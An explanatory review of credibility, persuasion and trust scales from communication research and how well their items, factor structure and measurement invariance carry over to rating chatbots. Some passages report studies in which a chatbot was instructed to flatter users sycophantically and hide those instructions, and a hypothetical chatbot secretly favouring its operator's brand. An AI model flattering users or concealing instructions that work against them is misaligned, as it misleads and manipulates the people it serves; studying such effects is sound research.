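# Measuring the credibility and persuasiveness of AI-generated content with scales from communication research

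## Credibility, persuasion and trust scales and how a scale is validated

Communication research is the study of how messages inform and influence people. Since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers in the field have measured credibility, persuasiveness and trust mainly by asking people to rate what they read or hear. Respondents give numerical ratings of how honest the speaker seemed, how accurate the text was or how convincing they found the argument. Researchers call a set of such questions a scale. They designed the best-known scales for speakers, newspapers, publicity campaigns and automated machinery, and now also use them to rate chatbots' answers.

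Researchers can measure a person's response to an AI-generated answer in several ways. Suppose a driver with hay fever asks a chatbot which antihistamine to take before a long journey, and it recommends a newer one because newer antihistamines tend to cause much less drowsiness than older ones. Source credibility is how competent, honest and concerned for the driver's interests the chatbot seems, and this perceived concern is called goodwill. Message credibility is how accurate and believable the text seems, regardless of who wrote it. Perceived message effectiveness (PME) is how convincing the driver rates the answer. Actual message effectiveness (AME) is whether the driver's opinion or purchase changed, compared with the driver's own response before reading the answer or with similar people who read nothing.

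Trust also differs from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a source will serve one well when one cannot be sure, while reliance is behaviour, such as the driver buying the recommended pill. A person may trust an adviser and ignore the advice, or distrust the adviser and take the advice anyway because the pharmacy is shut. Whether the driver *should* have relied on the chatbot is a separate question that depends on whether the advice was right.

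### The established scales

Much of the work on source credibility descends from the Yale psychologist Carl Hovland. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave history students a booklet of four short articles on current controversies. They prepared two versions of each article, which drew opposite conclusions from much the same facts, and attributed each version to a trusted source in some booklets and a distrusted source in others. An article on atomic submarines, for example, carried the name of either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Five days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated opinion survey, the students had rated the trustworthiness of a long list of sources on a five-point scale; 93.7% thought Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1.3% thought *Pravda* was. A quiz after the reading showed that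 the students had learned about the same amount from both kinds of source, with 84.0% and 81.5% of items correct. But the net shift in opinion towards the article's position was 23.0% of cases for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones.

That is a large effect of credibility on persuasion, but it did not hold for every topic. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist whom 21.2% of the students thought trustworthy produced a net shift of 16.7%, compared with 12.9% for *Fortune* magazine, which 89.2% thought trustworthy. Each source had about thirty readers, so this difference may well be noise. By the follow-up four weeks later, students had come to accept material that they had discounted when they first read it.

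In 1953, Hovland and two co-authors divided source credibility into expertise (the ability to make valid assertions) and trustworthiness (the receiver's confidence that the source is honest). Nearly everyone since has kept those two parts, but there has been much less agreement on a third. In *Believing in Credibility Measures*, Hanimann, Heimann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 259 credibility scales from studies published between 1951 and 2018 and found that the most common third parts were goodwill, attractiveness and "character".

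Credibility scales include goodwill largely because of James McCroskey and Jason Teven, whose 1999 scale measures competence, goodwill and trustworthiness, following Aristotle's account of what makes a speaker believable. McCroskey's *Source Credibility Measures* prints all eighteen items. Each is a pair of opposites with the numbers 1 to 7 between them, a format called a semantic differential. Competence has pairs such as intelligent/unintelligent and inexpert/expert; trustworthiness has honest/dishonest and phony/genuine; goodwill has "cares about me" and "has my interests at heart", each paired with its opposite. In the printed instructions, respondents rate "your manager" or, if they are out of work, their most recent supervisor. Hanimann and colleagues found a small, distinct cluster of scales that derive mostly from this one, and researchers had used almost all of them on individual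 speakers online. A chatbot that talks in the first person resembles such a speaker, so the scale is an obvious choice.

For a long time, message credibility had no scale of its own. Researchers borrowed items from source credibility scales, which confused the credibility of a text with that of its author. In *Measuring message credibility*, Appelman and Sundar (2016) introduced a three-item scale on which respondents rate how well "accurate", "authentic" and "believable" describe the content. They built and tested it for news, where "authentic" has a fairly settled meaning, but it is less clear what the word means for a chatbot's answer.

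PME scales come from the planning of publicity campaigns, where researchers want to estimate which draft will work before anyone pays to run it. Some items ask about overall impact, such as how persuasive or convincing the message is, and others ask about particular attributes. *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2008) found both kinds of judgement among 155 students and 100 members of the public, though the two may reduce to one broader judgement. It also found that most raters had more than one person or group in mind when they judged a message's effect, and that those with more in mind gave higher ratings. A PME score for the antihistamine answer might therefore describe the effect on the driver, on other drivers or on people in general. Researchers disagree about how well such ratings track AME.

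The usual instrument for measuring trust in machines is a twelve-item checklist from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). It measures how far people trust the automation they operate, and Jian and colleagues developed it from words instead of a theory. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English sorted candidate words by whether they related to trust. Another 120 people rated how closely each of 96 words was related to trust or distrust. Thirty more took 30 of those words and judged how similar each was to every other, 435 pairs in all. Jian and colleagues then grouped the words by similarity and wrote a statement for each group. Respondents rate statements such as "The system is deceptive", "I am wary of the system" and "The system is dependable" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The statements leave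 out much of what the words meant, since "The system is reliable" represents a group that included honesty, promise, friendship and love.

### How researchers build and score a scale

The textbook procedure instead starts with a concept and develops items from it. Lambert and Newman (2022), in *Construct Development and Validation in Three Practical Steps*, reduce it to defining the quality, turning the definition into questions, and gathering evidence that the questions measure the quality. Choi, Zhu and Lee (2025), in *Developing an Information Credibility Scale for Social Media and AI-generated Content*, follow a nine-step version and have completed the early steps. They defined information credibility as trustworthiness combined with expertise, and treated freedom from "hallucination", a chatbot's fabrication of facts, as part of trustworthiness. They drew fifteen items from earlier literature,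 including "accurate", "unbiased", "sincere" and "benevolent", and wrote each as a statement with a five-point agreement scale. Two experts rated the items for relevance, and nine users discussed them in interviews.

The interviews revealed problems that statistical tests would have missed. Some users did not understand "pertinent", and one saw no difference between "accurate" and "correct". More seriously, some users thought trustworthiness and expertise were objective properties of the text and considered words like "sincere" too subjective to include, even though the scale is meant to record subjective impressions. The remaining steps are to give the items to a large sample, test them statistically and decide how long the scale should be.

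Choi and colleagues kept items that *reflect* a perception of credibility and left out those that help to *form* it. The distinction matters for factor analysis, which infers an unobserved quality, called a factor, from responses that rise and fall together from person to person. Responses should show this pattern if they all reflect one underlying impression, but things that contribute to credibility need not move together. For example, a text may cite good sources and be badly written.

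Nine of McCroskey and Teven's eighteen word pairs put the favourable word at 1 and the other nine put it at 7, so the scorer first reverses one set of nine (a 2 becomes a 6). Adding up the six items for each part then gives three totals, each between 6 and 42. McCroskey says the three must not be added together because they are separate judgements, even though they correlate. For example, people who find a manager competent also tend to find the manager honest.

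According to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), users of the trust checklist often reverse-score the distrust items and add them to the trust items to make one score. McCroskey forbids this, but Jian and colleagues gave users a reason to do it. Across the words in their study, ratings of relatedness to trust and to distrust correlated at about −0.95, so they treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension. That correlation shows only that words strongly related to trust tend to be weakly related to distrust. It does not show that a person who is wary of a particular system also lacks confidence in it, and many people are both confident in a chatbot and wary of it.

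### Reliability and validity

A scale is reliable, in the sense that matters most here, when its items agree with one another. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, for *k* items whose average correlation with one another is *r*, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers commonly accept anything above 0.70. McCroskey reports 0.80 to 0.94 for the three parts of the credibility scale. Hanimann and colleagues found an average of 0.87 across the 192 studies that reported a figure, and only three of them fell below 0.70.

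A scale is valid if its score means what its user claims it means, which is harder to establish than consistency. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is consistent but wrong, and a questionnaire can be further off if it measures a different quality altogether. A high alpha does not rule this out, because alpha rises with the number of items as well as with their agreement. If twelve items measure two unrelated qualities, six items each, with correlations of 0.6 within each set and zero between the sets, the average correlation over all 66 pairs is about 0.27 and alpha is 0.82. A researcher who looked only at alpha would report that the items form a reliable scale of a single quality.

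Yet papers often report only alpha. Of the 183 new or adapted scales in the review by Hanimann and colleagues, 28.4% had any reported test of validity and 8.2% had a reported pretest. Fewer than half of the 181 articles defined what they were measuring. The reviewers counted 198 different items, including "sexy", and found that researchers used many of the same words for sources, media and messages. The trust checklist had similar gaps when it was first published. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review of the instrument for researchers in human–robot interaction, gives it 46% on a list of good practices, because the original paper doesn't define trust or test reliability or validity. Its reviewers add that Jian and colleagues tested words, but may never have tested the finished statements.

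*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) later tested the checklist's validity with 270 Americans, who each read a short description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant for choosing a phone plan or a medical diagnosis app. The system performed well in half of the descriptions and badly in the other half. Scores were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher for the systems that performed well. Scores also rose with people's general readiness to trust machines, which is evidence of convergent validity, meaning that a scale correlates with other measures it should be related to. They showed no such link with readiness to trust other people. Scores were also a better predictor than age, education or the quality of the system of how far respondents said they would follow its recommendations.

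This is good evidence that the checklist responds to the right things. It is weaker evidence about behaviour, because nobody in the experiment used a system and the outcome was a second set of ratings that the same people made minutes after the first. The study also supports the warning about alpha. The twelve items had an alpha of 0.94, but a factor analysis of the same answers divided them into two factors, roughly distrust and trust.

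### Four tests for a chatbot

A scale that has been validated on managers or autopilots has to be validated again on chatbots, and it could fail in four ways.

One is the wording. Most employees can judge whether a manager has their interests at heart. When the driver with hay fever rates a chatbot on the same statement, he or she must first decide whether it means that the program has intentions, that the company behind it does, or that the answer was helpful. Respondents may interpret the statement differently, and the scorer, who sees only their numerical ratings, can't tell.

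A scale's items may also group differently when people rate a machine instead of a person. People may separate competence from honesty in a supervisor but not in a machine, where both might mean getting things right. Separate scores for the two would then report a distinction that respondents had not made. A quality that was assumed to be single can also split. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and fill in the trust checklist. The data did not fit the single dimension that Jian and colleagues proposed, and Scharowski and Brühlmann recommend treating trust and distrust as separate dimensions.

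Even if a scale's items make sense and group properly, a 5 for a chatbot may not mean the same as a 5 for a person. Respondents may call a chatbot "intelligent" compared with other software and a doctor "intelligent" compared with other doctors. Scores are comparable if the scale has measurement invariance, which means that equal scores stand for equal amounts of the quality in both kinds of target. Statisticians have formal tests for this. Jian and colleagues compared trust in people with trust in machines and found that words related to trust fell into a similar order for both (a rank correlation of 0.89). They took this as a sign that research on trust between people might carry over to machines. The result is encouraging, but similar vocabulary doesn't establish that scores are comparable, which they must be to support a claim that people find chatbots more credible than doctors.

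The last check is whether a scale's scores predict what they should. A credibility score should help predict whether people accept what they read, a PME score whether the message changes them, and a trust score whether they rely on the system. Jian and colleagues described the proper experiment for their own scale, which is to let a system's quality decline and see whether people both use it less and rate it lower. They had not run it, and called the scale a proposal until someone did. A correlation between trust and reliance would still not show whether the reliance was wise. To judge that, researchers need to know how often the system is right. They use the term trust calibration for how well people's trust or reliance matches this accuracy.

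### Three uses of a score

How much of this evidence a researcher needs depends on what the score is for. Describing impressions requires the least. A company that wants to know whether customers find its new chatbot more caring than its old one needs items that customers understand and that group as the company expects. It does not need to show that seeming more caring increases sales. But it should be careful about interpreting a single score on its own. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the trust checklist leans towards favourable ratings, so an average a little above the midpoint may reflect the questionnaire's bias more than people's trust in the machine. Comparing a chatbot with a human adviser also requires measurement invariance.

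Using ratings to predict influence requires different evidence. Someone who uses them to pick the most persuasive of ten messages, or to warn that a chatbot could sway voters, is predicting what people will think or do afterwards. The evidence must come from AME or observed reliance, measured with similar people and messages. The meaning of the items matters less for this purpose. If answers to a muddled question reliably predicted which messages change minds, a campaign planner could use them without knowing why they worked.

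The third use, judging quality or truth, is the most demanding, and credibility ratings are badly suited to it. Hovland and Weiss had readers judge identical texts under different names. Among readers who already agreed with an article, 78.3% thought the author was fair when the name was a trusted one, compared with 60.5% when it was not. The shares who thought the facts justified the conclusion were 71.7% and 51.2%. Because the texts were identical, differences in accuracy cannot explain the differences in ratings. Checking whether the chatbot was right about antihistamines would require the judgment of an expert, such as a pharmacist.

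## Human-speaker assumptions in the questionnaire items

Researchers who rate a chatbot with an established scale often change only the subject of each item. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), for example, measured competence with "The chatbot is intelligent" and trust with "I can trust the chatbot". The reworded items are grammatical, but their adjectives still rest on assumptions about a human speaker. McCroskey and Teven's eighteen word pairs are a good example, because nearly every pair rests on a slightly different assumption.

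### What the word pairs presuppose

Most of the competence words transfer easily to chatbots. "Intelligent", "bright", "competent" and "expert" can all describe performance, which people can judge without deciding what a chatbot is. "Informed" is a little harder. An informed manager has kept up with events, whereas a chatbot may answer from training data that ended months ago or from a web page it retrieved a second earlier. "Trained" transfers least well. It distinguishes managers who have had some preparation from those who have not, but every language model is trained, in the technical sense that engineers adjust it on large amounts of text, so a respondent who knows this can circle 7 for both a good chatbot and a bad one.

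The trustworthiness words assume more about the speaker. "Honest" assumes that the speaker has beliefs and could misstate them. A manager who gives the wrong date for a meeting in good faith is mistaken, not dishonest. "Moral" and "ethical" suggest a character that is evident in many situations, and "honorable" adds something like promises to keep. "Phony" can mean that a chatbot is a fake human, even if everything it says is correct, a meaning the word hardly ever has for managers.

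The problem is worst for the goodwill items. "Cares about me", "concerned with me" and "has my interests at heart" all assume that the speaker wants things to go well for the listener. "Self-centered" assumes that the speaker has a self whose interests might compete with the listener's. A respondent who thinks a chatbot has no self can truthfully give it the best possible score on that item, which then counts as goodwill. "Understanding" means sympathetic when it describes a manager, but when it describes a chatbot it may only mean that the chatbot grasped the question, which is a kind of competence.

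Respondents have no way to mark that a pair makes no sense to them. In McCroskey's printed instructions, the middle number, 4, means "undecided", and no option means "does not apply". Someone who marks 4 on all six goodwill items scores 24, the middle of the range. One person might do this because they can't tell whether the chatbot cares about them, and another because they think the question is silly.

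### Which source?

An employee who rates "your manager" knows whom the question is about. Suppose the driver with hay fever consulted a chatbot run by a pharmacy chain. The chain licenses the language model from another company, and a chain employee has written hidden instructions that favour the chain's own brand. The chatbot has a name and a friendly manner, and its answer cites a hospital's web page. The source could be the model, the named product, either company, the employee who wrote the instructions or the hospital. The driver might reasonably think that the hospital is expert, the chatbot is pleasant and the chain is self-interested, but has only one set of ratings to express all this. The driver's persuasion knowledge, the awareness that someone is trying to persuade them and how, would concern the chain, but an item about "the chatbot" doesn't mention the chain.

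Citations also make credibility ratings harder to interpret. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), an interview study of chatbot users, linked credibility to the type and reputation of the cited source, such as a government website or an academic paper. They also doubted that chatbots could reliably supply genuine sources, and several had come across fabricated or inaccessible links. A low rating could therefore mean that the user thinks little of the cited page or suspects that it does not exist. Researchers would need further interviews to find out which source users usually have in mind.

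In an experiment with two chatbots, people readily rated the expertise of named characters. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people chat with "Drew", a friendly chatbot that made a false statement about health, for instance that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. For a third of them, a second chatbot called "Dr. Kerry" delivered the correction. This group rated Dr. Kerry's expertise at 5.59 out of 7 and Drew's at 4.72. The ratings were not unreasonable, since Dr. Kerry was right where Drew was wrong. But Sen and Lee had designed both characters, and they chose the title "Dr." because earlier research found that signs of expertise persuade more people. The scores therefore describe how the two characters came across, not the expertise of the software or of the people who wrote the script.

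Choi and colleagues point out that older definitions of credibility assume an identifiable person or site operator, so they have respondents rate an "information object", such as a post or a chatbot's answer, instead of its source. This works for message credibility, but a score for one text can't show whether people would believe the next text from the same source. The items also still include "sincere" and "benevolent", which require respondents to imagine a speaker.

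Who counts as the source also affects who gets the blame. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews the concern that describing AI as a trustworthy agent can shift responsibility from developers to the system. A credibility scale that names only the chatbot also leaves out the developer, so a company's product could score very well even if customers thought the company was dishonest.

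### A speaker who stays the same

People who rate a manager have usually known that manager for a while, and the manager's character is fairly stable from day to day. A chatbot's manner, however, can change with a few lines of text. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and not to disclose those instructions. In earlier experiments that they cite, people trusted such a sycophantic (flattering and agreeable) system more than one that was not sycophantic. A credibility score therefore applies to a model together with its instructions, and there is no reason to expect it to stay the same if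 either changes.

People are inconsistent too. A manager may be charming to clients and curt with staff, but staff can learn this about the manager. Chatbot users have less chance to learn about such differences, because they seldom see the chatbot's instructions and may not notice when a company replaces the underlying model without changing the chatbot's name.

Personalisation also makes ratings harder to interpret. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the classic experiments on social responses to computers typically involved a single session with a machine that followed fixed rules, while current chatbots adapt to users and retain information about them. Two respondents who rate the same chatbot may therefore have dealt with different speakers. If one gives it a 6 for sensitivity and the other a 2, a researcher would normally attribute the difference to taste or error, but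 both ratings might be accurate. Researchers can reduce the problem by recording the model version, the instructions and the conversation, and by reporting the score as specific to that set-up.

### Intentions that can be honest or deceptive

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to ask whether a machine is trustworthy. As Everett and colleagues explain the argument, genuine trust depends on the other party having good will or responding to commitments. A chair can do neither, so people can rely on it but not trust it, and the same is true of AI. Everett and colleagues reply that even if this is right, people may still *treat* AI systems as things they can trust, and whether they do is a question for psychology. They cite a preprint whose participants thought it made sense to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

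They also separate performance trust (whether the machine is accurate and reliable) from moral trust (whether it is ethical and sincere). They argue that moral trust requires only that people judge the machine as if it had morals, whether or not it does.

That is a fair defence of asking the question, but it leaves open what the answers are about. In Sen and Lee's experiment, another third of the participants saw Drew correct its own false statement. They rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59, compared with 4.79 when Dr. Kerry made the correction and 4.76 when a web page did. One participant said that a willingness to check and correct statements made Drew seem more honest, and another thought Drew had believed the false statement when making it. But Sen and Lee had selected the statement in a pilot study and planned the correction in advance, and Drew had no sincere belief about spinach.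 Only the researchers could have been honest or deceptive, and they did not reveal until afterwards that the chatbot might say false things.

Participants were responding to the fact that Drew had withdrawn a false claim. An item such as "It corrected its mistakes" would record this without requiring them to guess at a motive. Most chatbots don't follow a script as closely as Drew did, and it is disputed whether a language model has beliefs that it could misstate. Researchers can investigate this question by comparing what a model says with its instructions, data and actions, but a survey respondent who has read only a few answers can't make that comparison.

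Politeness is another source of confusion. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) reports that people judge polite systems more trustworthy even where politeness no longer serves its social function. A manager who stays polite under pressure shows some self-control and perhaps some regard for the staff, whereas a chatbot's politeness may show only that a developer preferred it.

### Expertise from one answer to the next

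The word "expert" is useful because it implies competence across related topics. A pharmacist who explains antihistamines well probably knows about decongestants, since the same degree covered both. A chatbot's competence also carries over to some extent, but it can give a sound answer about antihistamines and then invent a drug interaction in the same confident tone. People have long experience of judging pharmacists, and much less basis for judging how far a chatbot's competence extends.

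Errors are hard to interpret for the same reason. Everett and colleagues report that trust in an algorithm falls quickly when it makes mistakes, especially on tasks people consider easy. Losing trust this way makes sense with a human adviser, because someone who fails at easy tasks will probably fail at hard ones. But language models can fail at tasks people find trivial and still succeed at tasks few people can do.

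Everett and colleagues therefore think researchers should specify which AI people trust, and to do what. In a survey of 48,340 people around the world, respondents trusted AI for healthcare more than they trusted generative AI (systems that produce text or images). The driver's chatbot fits both categories. A rating of its expertise "on hay fever medicines" would be easier to interpret than a rating of its general expertise, and easier to compare with how often it is right about those medicines.

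### The machine heuristic

Respondents who don't know what a particular chatbot is like may rely on their beliefs about machines, a shortcut that the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar called the machine heuristic. Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, traces the heuristic to a 2001 experiment in which people rated news higher in quality, but not in credibility, when it had supposedly been selected by a computer rather than a human editor. In 2008 Sundar proposed that readers assume a machine's choice of story is objective and free from ideological bias.

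The shortcut seems to affect behaviour as well as ratings. In *Machine Heuristic* (2019), 160 people making airline reservations were more likely to reveal their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. Penn State, Sundar's university, quotes him as saying that the type of agent made no difference to people who did not hold the belief. He also warned that a machine may have no ulterior motives while the people who develop and run it do, which again raises the problem of identifying the source.

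People hold both positive and negative beliefs about machines. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a positive machine heuristic, the belief that an algorithm is more objective and precise than a human, from a negative one, the belief that it lacks human subjective judgement. Both beliefs helped to predict how far 291 American adults trusted fact-checkers. *Machine heuristic* (2024), which introduced a scale for such beliefs, found that the labels people attach to machines include "expert" and "fair" but also "rigid" and "superfluous".

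The two forms can affect a single credibility score in opposite directions. Someone might give a human stranger a 4 on all six goodwill pairs, for a total of 24. The same person might give a chatbot a 7 for not being self-centred, believing that machines have no self-interest, but a 2 for sensitivity and a 3 for understanding, believing that machines have no feelings. With 4s on the other three pairs, the total is again 24. The equal totals don't reflect the person's quite different views of the stranger and the chatbot. McCroskey's rule against adding up the three parts would not help, because the opposing beliefs affect items within one part.

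Opposing beliefs can also cancel out across people. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* starts from the observation that some users apply the positive form and others the negative. If the two groups are about equal in size and strength of feeling, averaging their answers will make it look as if nobody cares whether the source is a machine. *When AI moderates online content* (2022), an experiment with 676 people, found that users trusted AI as much as humans to moderate posts, but that their trust in AI depended on which heuristic came to mind. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content*, users who thought of AI's accuracy and objectivity trusted it more, and those who thought of its inability to make subjective judgements trusted it less.

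Waddell also describes a 2019 study by Liu and Wei in which readers judged supposedly automated news more objective than human-written news but rated the human author higher for expertise. A researcher who asked only about objectivity would have concluded that readers preferred the automated news.

However, we should not attribute too much to the heuristic. In *Normalizing AI*, a study of 233 people, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) found that those who endorsed the heuristic more strongly gave higher source credibility ratings, but that ratings did not differ significantly between a human journalist and an AI news bot. A difference appeared only among people who scored high on the heuristic, in an analysis the researchers added afterwards. Some people who think well of machines may simply rate any source generously.

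### Social responses to computers

Defenders of the old items can point out that people respond to computers socially. This claim, known as "Computers Are Social Actors", goes back to experiments by Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues in the 1990s. According to *The User-In-Context Framework*, people returned a computer's politeness, applied gender stereotypes to computers with gendered cues and favoured computers on their own team. They did so even while denying that computers deserved social treatment. If people treat a chatbot as a speaker, items written for human speakers may suit it well enough.

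One of the founding experiments has since failed to replicate. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated a 1994 study in which a computer taught people facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. In 1994, with ten people in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, as though people were being polite to the computer that had taught them. Heyselaar tested 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both groups.

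Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is still new, in which case they may eventually stop responding this way to chatbots. The replication undermines the original claim that the response is automatic and unaffected by experience. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because the desktop computer never called itself "I" and had no voice or face. Heyselaar also acknowledges that participants may have assumed the two computers shared data and been polite to both. Sen and Lee's participants did seem to respond socially to Drew. One forgot that Drew was an AI, and all three groups rated its social attractiveness above 6 out of 7.

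Even a strong social response to chatbots would not fully justify using these questionnaires. People in the early experiments behaved socially towards computers while denying that they should, and a questionnaire collects explicit judgements. The 1994 experiment also found that people rated a machine more favourably when they entered the ratings on that same machine. If the same is true of chatbots, researchers who collect credibility ratings inside the chat window will get inflated scores, and a stronger social response will inflate them more.

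### How far the defence reaches

The defence that these items measure impressions rather than actual traits works well when a study only describes impressions. Readers can agree that Sherlock Holmes is intelligent and not especially warm, although he does not exist, and people can agree that one chatbot seems more caring than another without deciding whether either cares about anyone. Respondents need only use the words consistently. The defence fails if half of them rate the company behind the chatbot and the other half rate the tone of the answer, since the average then describes neither. It is also weak for comparisons with people, because a chatbot may score well on "self-centered" because it has no self, while a doctor may score well for being generous.

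Goodwill ratings might predict what people do even if the machine has no goodwill, which would be enough to justify using them to predict influence. There is some indirect support for this. Ibrahim and colleagues showed some participants a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered moral trust by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on its wording, and performance trust by 0.11. But participants who saw it felt just as understood, validated and cared for as those who did not, and it did not reliably change how far they thought they were in the right or whether they meant to repair the relationship.

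Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that flattery works by making people feel cared for, and that the warnings did not change this feeling. If so, goodwill items might predict influence better than honesty items. But nobody varied that feeling separately, so this is a guess. The changes in trust were also small enough that a matching change in influence could have gone undetected.

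In other studies, higher trust ratings did not come with clearly greater persuasion. The three kinds of correction in Sen and Lee's experiment reduced belief in the false statement about equally, although Drew's trustworthiness ratings differed by about 0.8 points. With 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in belief. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural preprint in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, treats credibility as a possible aid to persuasion, not as proof that it happened.

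The defence does not help with judging quality or truth, because a social response to a chatbot is a fact about the person responding. Every participant in Sen and Lee's experiment heard a false statement from Drew, but those who saw it correct itself rated its expertise at 5.52, compared with 4.72 and 4.78 in the other two groups. They may have been right to value the correction, but nobody could have used their rating to determine whether spinach is a good source of iron.

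### Verdicts on the eighteen items

The table gives the favourable word or phrase from each pair. The suggested wordings are untested starting points.

| Item | What it assumes about the speaker | Verdict for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent, bright, competent | Good performance on mental tasks | Keep, and specify the chatbot and the task |
| Expert | Knowledge that carries over between questions | Reword for a topic: "expert on hay fever medicines" |
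| Informed | Up-to-date knowledge | Reword: "The answer used current information" |
| Trained | Preparation that other speakers may lack | Drop, since it is true of every language model |
| Honest | Beliefs that the speaker could misstate | Reword as conduct: "It corrected its mistakes"; rate the company separately |
| Trustworthy | Both reliability and good motives | Split into reliability of the answers and motives of the company |
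| Genuine | No pretence | Reword to separate "pretends to be human" from "gives false information" |
| Moral, ethical | A lasting character behind the conduct | Reword: "The advice was ethical" |
| Honorable | A word to keep and a reputation to lose | May have no referent in a model; can apply to a company |
| Cares about me, concerned with me | Feelings towards the listener | May have no referent; substitute "It made me feel cared for" |
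| Has my interests at heart | An intention to benefit the listener | Split: "The answer served my interests" and "The company puts my interests first" |
| Not self-centered | A self with competing interests | Drop, since lack of a self earns full marks |
| Sensitive | Awareness of the listener's feelings | Reword: "The answer took my feelings into account" |
| Understanding | Sympathy | Split: "It understood my question" and "The answer was sympathetic" |

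## Factor-analytic studies of old and new scales applied to AI

Reading the items shows where respondents could misunderstand a question, but not how many do or how much it affects their scores. Some misunderstandings change which ratings correlate, and factor analysis is the standard way to detect these changes.

### How factor analysis works

Researchers collect ratings from several hundred people and calculate the correlation between every pair of items. They look for the smallest number of factors that could account for these correlations. Adding factors always improves the match, so they commonly keep only those that explain clearly more than factors extracted from random numbers would. Each item has a loading on each factor, which measures how closely its ratings follow that factor.

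Researchers can use loadings to check whether a single factor explains the correlation between two items. If it does, the correlation should equal the product of the items' standardised loadings. For example, if "dependable" loads at 0.9 and "reliable" at 0.8, their correlation should be 0.72. A correlation of 0.88 would mean that the items have something else in common, often similar wording. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports such a pair in the eleven-item Trust in AI Scale. One item stated that the AI "likely cares about our well-being" and the other that it "is likely sincerely concerned about addressing the problems of human users", and respondents seem to have treated them as nearly the same question.

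In an exploratory analysis, researchers derive the groups of items from the data. In a confirmatory analysis, they decide beforehand which items belong to which factor and check how closely the predicted correlations match the observed ones. They summarise the match with fit indices. By convention, CFI should be at least 0.95, RMSEA below 0.06 and SRMR no higher than 0.08. A model often meets the cutoff for one index but misses another on the same data.

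Factor analysis identifies which items group together, but researchers choose the label for each group by reading its items. The six goodwill items could therefore form a clear factor for chatbots even if every respondent had rated the politeness of the answer rather than the chatbot's goodwill.

### Measurement invariance

A scale can have a clear factor structure for chatbots and still be useless for comparing them with people. Comparison requires measurement invariance, and researchers test for it with a model of how an underlying judgement becomes a rating. For each item,

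$$x = \tau + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

Here *x* is the rating and η (eta) is the respondent's underlying judgement of the source, for example how credible they find it. The loading λ is how many points the rating rises when that judgement rises by one unit. The intercept τ is the item's average rating when the underlying judgement is zero, which researchers usually set at the average for one group. The error ε covers everything else that affected the rating, and it averages zero over many people.

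Researchers fit the model to ratings of people and ratings of chatbots together, adding restrictions one at a time:

- Configural invariance requires the same items to belong to the same factors for both kinds of source.
- Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that a one-unit improvement in the underlying judgement raises the rating equally for both. Researchers can then ask whether, say, credibility rises with age at the same rate for both.
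- Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. Only then do equal average scores stand for equal average judgements.

If a restriction makes the fit noticeably worse, the scale fails at that level. An even stricter level also requires equal error, but researchers don't need it to compare averages.

Goodwill items are likely to violate scalar invariance. In a hypothetical study, people rate a pharmacist and a chatbot from 1 to 7 on three competence items and three goodwill items, and a researcher averages all six into one credibility score. People find the two sources equally credible, so η = 1 for both, and every loading is 0.8. But people hesitate to agree that software cares about them, however credible they find it, so the chatbot's goodwill items have lower intercepts.

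| Hypothetical items | τ for pharmacist | τ for chatbot | Average rating of pharmacist | Average rating of chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three competence items | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Three goodwill items | 4.0 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| All six | | | 4.8 | 4.2 |

The chatbot scores 0.6 points lower than the pharmacist, although the example assumes that people find both equally credible. Each unit of credibility adds only 0.8 points, so the chatbot would have to be 0.75 units more credible than the pharmacist to get the same score. Comparing two chatbots would still work, since both would have the same low intercepts. A more credible chatbot with η = 2 would average 5.0, and its 0.8-point lead over the first chatbot would accurately reflect the difference in credibility.

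A test of scalar invariance would catch this problem because the goodwill items don't follow the same pattern as the competence items. It would miss a bias that affected every item equally. If all six intercepts were 0.6 points lower for chatbots, the items would still follow the same pattern, and the bias would appear in the model as a real difference in credibility of 0.75 units. Researchers therefore need some items that they have independent reason to think work the same way for both sources. "Intelligent" and "competent" are plausible candidates.

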